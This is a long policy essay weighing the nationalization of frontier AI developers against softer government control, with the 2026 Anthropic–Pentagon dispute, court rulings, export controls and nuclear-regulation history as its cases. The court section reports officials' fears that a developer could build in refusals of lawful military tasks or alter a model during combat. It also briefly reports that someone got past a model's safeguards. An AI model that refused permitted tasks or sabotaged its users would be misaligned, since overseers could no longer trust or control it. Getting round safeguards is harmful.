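In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization without waiting for a crash. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society cannot leave in the hands of "oligarchs". He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works on AI. After readers mistook the column for a call for a bailout, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) clarified that he wanted the owners to get nothing and called the matter "a sovereignty question".

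One of Ackerman's examples is a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He unfairly treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. The example still supports his point about sovereignty, because a private company is helping to decide how dangerous its product must be before the government can block it.

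How the United States handles nuclear weapons also supports the case for public ownership. Private companies help make the parts, but the government never lets them possess a complete weapon, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. If an AI model could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, it would be strange to let a company own the model.

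The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker on preventing proliferation. States can control nuclear weapons because building them requires scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions. Seizing American companies would also not affect Chinese developers or freely available models.

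Ackerman's plan could also strengthen institutions he distrusts. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the "Security State", yet he wants the president to take them over using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry. He admitted in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a 2025 article in his newsletter Forever Wars, that the law might not allow outright nationalisation, and he imagined the military running the data centres. He hopes that socialists in government would turn the industry towards civilian uses, but until they win power, whoever is president would control the seized technology.

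The danger of AI is not enough to justify government ownership, because it is also a reason for nobody to build the next model. Public ownership might make it easier to stop development, since a government that owned the laboratories could order them to stop without fighting their shareholders, but it would make people safer only if the government was willing to give that order.

### The security forecast

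Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. This might not be nationalisation in the legal sense, since the government could work with the laboratories as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Private companies could later develop civilian uses.

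Aschenbrenner argued that a start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies, and that a chief executive should not have sole command of what could become the most powerful military technology. He also argued that the government could give up part of America's lead over China to delay development for safety, which competing companies would find hard to agree on. He wanted the government to reach superintelligence before its rivals, whereas Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to stop chasing AGI.

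*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 most of his technical forecasts were doing well, including models that spend longer thinking before they answer and shortages of electricity. His political forecasts had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the Energy Department's national laboratories for AI-assisted science. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, but the mission did not bring the private laboratories under government command. Aschenbrenner had asked, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", but that same month the administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

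In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The dispute was over how the military could use a product, and the government did not try to take over Anthropic's research. The next month Sam Altman said it might be better if AGI were a government project but doubted that this would happen on the current course, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

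AI has therefore advanced roughly as fast as Aschenbrenner expected without causing the government takeover he called inevitable. He could fairly reply that his deadline has not passed and that governments often act late and then suddenly, as they did over Covid in March 2020. But the record so far suggests that more powerful models alone are not enough to make the government take over.

Aschenbrenner also admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how to run such a project well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) partly addresses this by proposing that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model. A risk team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

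### Building a public model instead

A government can also build its own model without taking over private companies. In September 2025, the Swiss public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and code.

*Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, a 2026 essay by Schneier and Sanders, proposes that universities and public agencies build a model for uses such as reading medical scans, tutoring children and matching people to jobs. Despite its title, the essay does not propose taking over any company. The money for the model could come from the C$2 billion that Canada is investing in computing over five years.

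Apertus was cheap to train. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that training its largest version took about three months and more than 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $18 million. Anthropic spent more than 500 times as much on research computing in the first half of 2026. That total covers all of Anthropic's research rather than one training run, but the difference in scale is still enormous. A site with 100,000 similar chips, a size that some countries and cloud companies have announced, could complete the Apertus run in two and a half days. Canada's C$2 billion is roughly what Anthropic spent on research computing in an average month.

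Apertus cost little, but it is weaker than the main commercial models. Schneier and Sanders put it a year or two behind them but think it is good enough for the vast majority of uses. According to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, it had passed four million downloads a year after its release, though weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also work with images and audio (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*). On the project's own site, *Apertus*, the Swiss AI Initiative calls the model competitive with top open models of the same size, which are much smaller than the best commercial models.

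Schneier and Sanders go too far when they take Apertus as proof that practical AI does not need frequent, very expensive training runs. An older model may be enough for a civil servant summarising a letter, but Anthropic's revenue shows that many customers will pay for something better. A model a year or two behind would also be little use to researchers studying the dangers of the newest models, or to a government trying to stay ahead of China.

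Apertus also had to share its supercomputer with other scientists. Coles and colleagues report that checks on thousands of websites set off alarms at internet providers because the traffic looked like a cyberattack. If the providers had blocked the centre, unrelated research would have suffered. The team also had little feedback from users, which private developers collect from their own products. In September 2026 it arranged to collect some from volunteers who use the Swiss company Proton's assistant, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). More computing capacity and more users would help with both problems, but would increase the model's cost.

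### Who would work there

A government that takes over a developer could lose the people who make it valuable. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier laboratory for a few years, makes this argument in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* The best researchers may earn 50 times as much as good ones, and in California they can move freely to a rival. In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's safeguards and a few senior people leave. Work slows, customers go elsewhere, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. A good team is also hard to replace. Meta offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not caught up with the leaders.

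Schneier and Sanders would pay staff civil-service rates and let anyone who objected leave. Their plan begins after a crash, which makes this more realistic because fewer rivals could then afford high salaries. But if only OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Google could still hire anyone it wanted.

The government could also pay more. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories belong to the government but employ their staff through contractors, outside the civil-service pay scale. Schneier and Sanders's plan could use the same arrangement, though it would then save less on salaries.

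Another reply is that some people would accept lower pay for public work. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argues that staff with a sense of mission would cost less and could help the government judge what private companies are selling. jhallard's account gives this some support, since OpenAI attracted top researchers as a non-profit, when it offered little chance of wealth, and many leading researchers are now rich enough not to need a high salary. But jhallard also expects people with strong convictions to be the first to leave if they dislike what the government does with their work. A public laboratory that helped hospitals would recruit them more easily than one that built weapons.

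In Ackerman's view, losing staff might even be an advantage if it slowed the technology down. Their departure would not help if they took their knowledge to another developer.

### What each version predicts

| Position | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders: nationalise after market failure | Free models keep forcing prices down, and OpenAI and Anthropic cannot earn back their training costs | Anthropic makes steady operating profits for several years, although free models stay close behind |
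| Ackerman: private owners are too dangerous | Companies release or lose control of dangerous models despite strict laws | Companies obey laws that make them hold dangerous models back |
| Aschenbrenner: the state will take charge | By the end of 2028, the leading laboratories' core researchers work on one government-led project | In 2029, rival companies are still training the most capable models separately |
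| Public models are good enough | Public agencies rely on them for everyday work | Agencies that could use a public model keep paying for private ones |

A large defence contract should not count as confirming Aschenbrenner's view, since four American developers already had contracts with the Pentagon in 2025. Ackerman's position is the hardest to test, because a government that seized the companies might be just as careless with their models. Even a crash would support only the first half of Schneier and Sanders's argument. The second half, that a public laboratory could keep its staff and customers, will remain untested until a country tries it.

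## The case for government control without ownership

A government that takes over an AI developer has to pay for it, run it and persuade its staff to stay. It may be able to avoid all this by directing a privately owned company through contracts, licences and export rules. The United States tried this with Anthropic in 2026, with mixed results. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing, but a separate government order restricted access to two of its models.

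### The levers

"Soft nationalisation" began as a forecast, an alternative to Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single national AI project. On this view, the American government will add controls one at a time as AI becomes more important to national security, and will buy or seize a company only if those controls fail.

| What the government controls | Lighter version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|
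| Who may use a model | Developers check customers' identities and report misuse | A state agency decides who gets access |
| What developers may train | Developers report large training runs | Each large run needs approval, or the government bans it |
| Who works on it | Key researchers need security clearances | Researchers may not move to rival countries, or must work for the state |
| Where the chips go | Companies register chips and large data centres | Companies need permits for chips, or the state allocates them |

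Many of these controls have precedents. American nuclear inspectors work permanently at power plants, drug companies need approval before selling a new medicine, and the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

Several light controls can together give a government a lot of power. Suppose foreign governments offer American AI researchers tens of millions of dollars a year in cash, which developers that pay mostly in shares cannot match. The US government could forbid key researchers to take the jobs, station officials in the laboratories to decide who counts as key, and fund joint research that pays better. It would then have a lot of influence over who works where, without owning any shares. But most industries face some rules like these, and it would be odd to call them all nationalised. The term fits best when officials make a particular company's decisions,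 such as which customers it may serve.

One reason to prefer control to ownership is that it costs the government less. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December 2026, while a licensing office costs little more than its staff's salaries. But some of the cost shifts to other people. A three-month delay could cost Anthropic's shareholders more than $100 billion, while the regulator that ordered it would pay nothing. Having no stake in the company frees the regulator from a conflict of interest, but it also makes it easier to order delays that aren't worth their cost.

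The other reason is that developers keep competing, so they have to go on improving their models, and the government can switch supplier if one disappoints it or refuses its terms. But they also keep racing each other, which Aschenbrenner wanted to stop with a single project.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a path from gathering information, to setting conditions on training and release, to running secret government projects inside private companies. The United States has already taken some of the milder steps. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to share safety test results. President Trump's order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order did not require a licence, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now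 expects early access anyway.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let the military use its Claude models for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The only two main uses they ruled out were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude or stop it by technical means, so these limits existed only in the contract.

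*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

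The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could forbid the military to do something lawful.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

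Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

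The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement and excluded Anthropic only from contracts for national security systems. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By then the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were already ending their use of Claude.

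Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Main law at issue | A defence procurement law and the Constitution | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: refused to block the designation |
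| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had based its whole case on a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. The government later backed away from that claim, since Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could build its own moral views into a model before delivery, and that the company's behaviour in the press showed it could not be trusted. Lin ruled that Trump and Hegseth had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had given it no chance to defend itself first. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

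The Washington court accepted the argument about trust. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges had already refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

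The judges' worry is reasonable in principle. Developers decide in training what a model will refuse to do, and tests can miss a refusal that appears only in unusual situations. But this is true of every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos, a new and more powerful Anthropic model. A spy agency would be unlikely to use a model from a company that the government seriously suspected of sabotage.

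Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on more practical grounds. He writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations. Such uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but it does not justify banning every military contractor from buying Claude for its own offices.

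Lin's ruling and the Washington ruling can both stand, at least for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' conclusion that officials had "ample support" for treating Claude's presence there as a security risk. The wider boycott and Trump's order to civilian agencies remain unlawful under Lin's ruling.

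Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases.

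### What it cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract itself was too small to give the government much power over Anthropic. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, which is little more than Anthropic earned in a single day in the third quarter of 2026.

The boycott was far more dangerous. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

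Losing computing capacity might have hurt Anthropic more than losing sales. Google supplies much of that capacity and also sells AI to the Pentagon. If Hegseth's announcement had taken full effect, Google would have had to stop doing one or the other. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

The feared losses do not show up in Anthropic's accounts. Quarterly revenue more than tripled between the start of the year and the third quarter. The government's lawyers cited the company's rising valuation as evidence that it had not suffered. Lin answered that her March order, issued less than a month after Trump's announcement, had stopped most of the harm. The accounts don't show who is right. They also show little of the September ruling's effect, because it came five days before the third quarter ended. After the ruling, Anthropic still completed a record share sale in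 November.

In October, Anthropic was still warning investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). By then, the company had also had trouble with the Commerce Department.

### The export controls of June 2026

In June the government used export controls to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and public reports said Amazon's cloud business had alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction.

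Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June to try to end the suspension. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then the company faced accusations of "recklessness", and more than a hundred cybersecurity experts wanted the government to reverse its decision. The restriction did not permanently keep Anthropic's strongest public models off the market, since the company put a successor, Fable 5.2, on general sale in November.

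The government's intervention in June was a more direct form of control than its action in the Pentagon dispute. In February it punished Anthropic for refusing a customer's terms, but in June it intervened between the company and its other customers. The Pentagon had wanted fewer limits on Claude, while the Commerce Department acted because it thought Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. Government control can make a developer more or less careful, depending on which officials use it and why.

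The Cairo Review argues that officials, cloud companies and developers improvised the process because nobody had settled who could hold back a model. Such improvisation makes American models riskier for foreign customers. A foreign bank that builds its software on one may now worry that Washington could restrict the model overnight. A freely downloadable Chinese model carries no such risk, because the bank can run its own copy.

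### Why a company in need is easier to direct

A threat works when refusing costs a company more than complying. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and a new government condition would cost each of them $300 million. The first gets 1% of its revenue from the government, so it would lose $100 million by refusing, and it refuses. The second gets 10%, so it would lose $1 billion by refusing, and it complies. If the second developer also has to raise money that year, its position is even weaker, because its investors would ask why it lost such a large customer.

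Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon because it had little government revenue and investors eager to fund it. OpenAI would find a similar fight harder, given its heavy losses and slow fundraising. The computing capacity it wants in the United Arab Emirates also depends on American permission to export the chips, and the government could delay that permission without mentioning OpenAI.

Cash from a stock market listing helps a developer resist financial pressure, but it does much less to secure the developer's physical needs. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The data centres will need chips, electricity and planning permission, and governments can delay all three. A developer with more capacity on order has more to lose from a quarrel with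 the officials who grant permits.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that a government cannot credibly be a shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority unless it keeps the roles strictly separate. He is mainly worried about public stakes, but much of the problem exists without them. In 2026 the same administration was Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and the regulator of its exports. The stated reason for the June restriction was a security flaw, not revenge. Even so, a developer that needs an export licence from one department may hesitate to refuse another department's contract terms.

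### Control that a developer asks for

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would give the government much more power over companies like his own. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

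The proposal uses some of the stronger tools of soft nationalisation. Unlike the Pentagon's campaign, it would apply to every frontier developer, so a company that obeyed would not lose customers to one that refused. Congress would also set the rules in advance, whereas Anthropic learned about the boycott from social media.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control, often by keeping out their competitors. Testing rules could keep competitors out. If the rules cost each company $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, while a start-up earning $500 million would pay 20%. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting companies that do not train the most powerful models, but a start-up that wanted to catch up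 would eventually have to pay.

The charge fits the rest of the plan less well. A waiting period hurts the leading developer most, because its rivals can use the time to catch up. The power to block training would also apply first to whoever was training the strongest models, often Anthropic. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Sacks could take that as a sign that the largest companies expect to benefit, but it could equally mean that none of them wants to slow down alone.

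Amodei's plan would also give new powers to the kind of officials who had just tried to punish his company for its views. An official who can block a training run for safety reasons could threaten to block one for other reasons. The California case suggests independent courts can limit such abuse, but the Washington case suggests judges may defer to officials who mention national security. A law would therefore need to define precisely what counts as a risk and let companies appeal quickly, since a developer could lose its lead while waiting for a ruling.

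### How China directs its developers

China owns few of its leading AI developers outright. The Cairo Review calls the country's approach "state steering". Developers must register their models with regulators and obey rules on data and cybersecurity. State-owned companies are important customers and partners, and they are building large computing centres. Officials can therefore influence a developer by deciding who gets contracts and computing capacity, or by telling its managers what they expect.

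The Chinese government could take over a developer more easily than the American government could, but it has less need to and has reasons not to. The best engineers want high pay, freedom to experiment and contact with researchers abroad, and a developer that spent its time reporting to officials might lose them. A 2025 law reaffirmed the importance of private companies to the economy, and official plans promise these companies computing capacity and support in attracting talent.

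The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. If so, private ownership is a poor guide to how closely a developer works with its country's armed forces.

Beijing might go further if an indispensable developer resisted its guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences, direct instructions and more party officials inside the company. A Chinese developer would have little hope of defeating these measures in court the way Anthropic did in California, so the government could get most of what it wanted without taking ownership. The greater danger for Beijing is giving so many instructions that its developers fall behind.

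## The case against the state as owner, and the record of state owners

Opponents of public ownership think that American officials would slow AI developers down in the same way, by giving them too many instructions. They also expect officials to use AI for political ends, and they worry that nobody could stop a government that owned the best models. The record supports some of these objections more than others. State-owned companies usually make less profit than private ones, but researchers disagree about whether they are less efficient. Governments interfere with private companies as well as the ones they own. The objection about unchecked power is the hardest to test and probably the most serious.

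### What the opponents fear

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that markets find good ideas by letting many companies try things and fail. Most people had never heard of some of today's leading AI developers a few years ago, so officials choosing which companies to back then would probably have missed them. Thierer expects developers under state control to compete for officials' favour instead of for customers. He draws partly on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry tend to protect the companies already in it. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that set American airlines' routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would solve this problem.

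Thierer's history is a little selective. His main example of what private experiment can achieve is the internet, but it grew out of a network that the US defence department paid for. The government later let almost anyone build on it, which is closer to what he wants for AI.

Thierer gives US Steel as an example of political interference. The Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he thinks officials with similar power over an AI developer would press it to change what its models say. People can see when a steel plant is kept open at its owners' expense, but a model that gave slightly slanted answers about an election could influence millions of people without their noticing.

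This power over information worries David Sacks too. In a passage that the R Street Institute quotes, he warns conservatives about a "Central Government AI" with even more control over what people know and do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, fears a social credit system, in which the state scores people's behaviour and rewards or punishes them. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech group, thinks a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

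The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* criticizes the views that President Trump shares with Senator Sanders. Trump said in June that on economics he and Sanders "have certain things that aren't that far apart". The institute expects the federal government to become the AI companies' regulator, customer, military partner and shareholder at once, until public decisions can't be distinguished from private ones. It thinks that a government that shares in a company's profits will "inevitably" share in its decisions. A Cato Institute article (2026) adds that a president could present political pressure as good stewardship of the public's investment.

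Some of these objections weaken each other. If state ownership made a developer slow and wasteful, its models would be less useful for controlling people, because private rivals would offer better ones. Opponents therefore need to show that the government would also hold back those rivals. Thierer thinks it would, because favoured companies would use their access to officials to keep competitors out.

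### Do state-owned companies perform worse?

In *From State to Market*, Megginson and Netter (2001) reviewed the research on state and private companies and concluded that private ones are more efficient and more profitable. Some of the studies they reviewed compare the two over the same period, and others follow companies before and after a government sells them.

It is hard to compare state-owned and private companies fairly. Governments often own a company because the market has failed to provide something, such as a rural railway that would lose money under any owner. If that railway does worse than a private one in a big city, state ownership may not be the reason.

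A study of 23 international airlines between 1973 and 1983 handled this problem better than most because it used comparable figures for costs and output. The researchers estimated that moving from full state to full private ownership would raise an airline's productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year in the long run. After ten years, the airline would be roughly 17% to 22% more productive than if it had stayed in state hands.

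Mühlenkamp (2013), in *From State to Market Revisited*, replied that many of these studies measure profit rather than efficiency. Suppose a public and a private water company each spend $80 million supplying similar towns. The private company charges its customers $100 million, and the public one charges $80 million. The private company makes $20 million more profit, but the two are equally efficient, and the public company's customers pay less.

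Mühlenkamp examined 19 earlier reviews, which cover about 250 studies in total. The figures below come from three of those reviews, and the last two rows come from the same one.

| Studies covered | Private better | No clear difference | State better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 studies using many measures | 104 | 35 | 14 |
| 68 studies of costs and productivity | 21 | 26 | 21 |
| 16 studies of competitive markets | 11 | 5 | 0 |
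| 16 studies of markets without competition | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Counting studies like this gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, and Mühlenkamp found that some reviews had counted the same work twice. But the difference between the first two rows is large. Private owners have a clear lead when researchers include profits and sales, but none when they look only at costs and productivity.

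Frontier AI is a very competitive market, so the third row, which favours private owners, is the most relevant. Several other reviews, however, found that competition narrows the gap, because it forces state-owned companies to improve too. Many of the studies are about rubbish collection, water or electricity, where the product hardly changes in a decade, whereas an AI model goes out of date within months. The airline study's result about the speed of improvement may therefore matter more for an AI developer than any result about costs.

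The evidence on partly state-owned companies, which Sanders's 50% plan would create, is inconsistent. One study of the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States found that partly state-owned companies were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones. A later study of Canadian companies by the same researchers found that partly state-owned companies did better than fully state-owned ones but much worse than private ones.

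Arctic exploration perhaps resembles AI research more than running a water company does. One study that Megginson and Netter include compared 35 government expeditions with 57 private ones between 1818 and 1909. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while the government ones accounted for most of the lost ships and lives. Schneier and Sanders can counter with America's public laboratories, which they credit with important advances in spaceflight and nuclear power. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. But it had one customer and one clear test of success, whereas a commercial AI developer must please millions of customers who want different things.

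Economists also blame "soft budget constraints" for poor results at state-owned companies. A government rarely lets a large company it owns go bankrupt, so the managers have less reason to control costs. This weakness could have a benefit at an AI developer, because a laboratory that could not go bankrupt would have less reason to release a model before it had finished testing it.

A state-owned company's results also depend on which government is in charge. Esade's *The impact of political ideology on state-owned enterprises performance* describes an analysis of 193 studies from 131 countries, in which Ruth Aguilera and colleagues found that state ownership did less harm to companies' financial results under right-leaning governments, especially where few institutions could block a change of policy. If the same is true of AI, the checks that prevent a government from misusing a developer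 could also make the developer less profitable. The developer's goals might also change after every election, even though its contracts for computing capacity can run for decades.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US government has controlled a dangerous new technology before. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. Private companies could not use the technology commercially, and secrecy rules kept most technical information from them.

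James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, uses the AEC as a warning against nationalising AI, because the government put weapons ahead of electricity. He has a point, since private companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if it relaxed the limits on information. But even after Congress ended the government's monopoly in 1954, most electricity companies held back because nuclear power would cost them much more than coal or oil for years. By August 1955 only five companies or groups had announced plans to build plants. Some Democrats in Congress thought the private sector was too slow and wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed.

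The AEC is more useful as evidence about safety. The 1954 law required it to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards, while it continued to make weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) calls these jobs "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over nuclear regulation, so he had no obvious reason to defend the old arrangement.

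The conflict soon affected the AEC's decision about a new reactor. In January 1956 a group of electricity companies asked to build an advanced reactor, a type engineers had little experience with, on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC wanted its programme of private reactors to succeed, and it granted a construction permit anyway, planning to settle the remaining safety questions before it let the plant operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

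AI resembles nuclear power in the 1950s in two ways. Regulators then had few firm standards and had to judge each reactor separately, as people who test new AI models often do now. Officials also feared losing a race. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, and fear of losing to China could make an American AI regulator as lenient as the AEC was.

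The AEC had to coax companies into nuclear power with free research and cheap fuel, whereas private investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI without such help. An AI regulator would therefore have less need to promote its industry.

The AEC also did not own the Michigan plant. Its conflict came from wanting the industry to grow, and a government can want that without owning any shares. Ownership would probably have made the conflict worse, since a refusal would have cost the government money.

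By the 1960s, critics were accusing the Atomic Energy Commission of weak rules on radiation, reactor safety and where to build plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which replaced it as regulator, says supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed that separate agencies should regulate and develop it. President Ford signed the law that split the two jobs on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new regulator opened in January 1975, and another agency took over nuclear development.

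A government that owned an AI developer could divide the work in the same way, with one agency as owner and another as regulator. But a later president can weaken such a division, as happened with nuclear power after about 50 years. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that officials from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, now sit on a board that is helping to overhaul the regulator under an order from Trump. The order also sets an 18-month deadline for reviewing reactor designs.

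### Owners who leave managers alone

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's "inevitably" is too strong, because some governments have owned shares without running the company. During the Second World War the United States seized the German and Japanese holdings in 17 American companies. It held 35% to 100% of each company's shares, in some cases for up to 23 years. The government replaced directors unusually often but generally left the managers in place. Megginson and Netter report that the companies did no worse than private competitors.

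The researchers could find good comparisons for only five of the companies, which is a large caveat to this result. The companies also faced competition, and the government wanted to sell them for a good price. A government that took over Anthropic because its models were dangerous would have other aims, and might never want to sell.

Norway's oil fund is a larger and more recent example. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, in thousands of companies. The finance ministry sets its rules, and part of the central bank chooses the investments. The fund buys shares only outside Norway and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. It refuses to invest in some companies, such as tobacco producers. It votes at the shareholders' meetings of the companies it invests in, but does not manage them.

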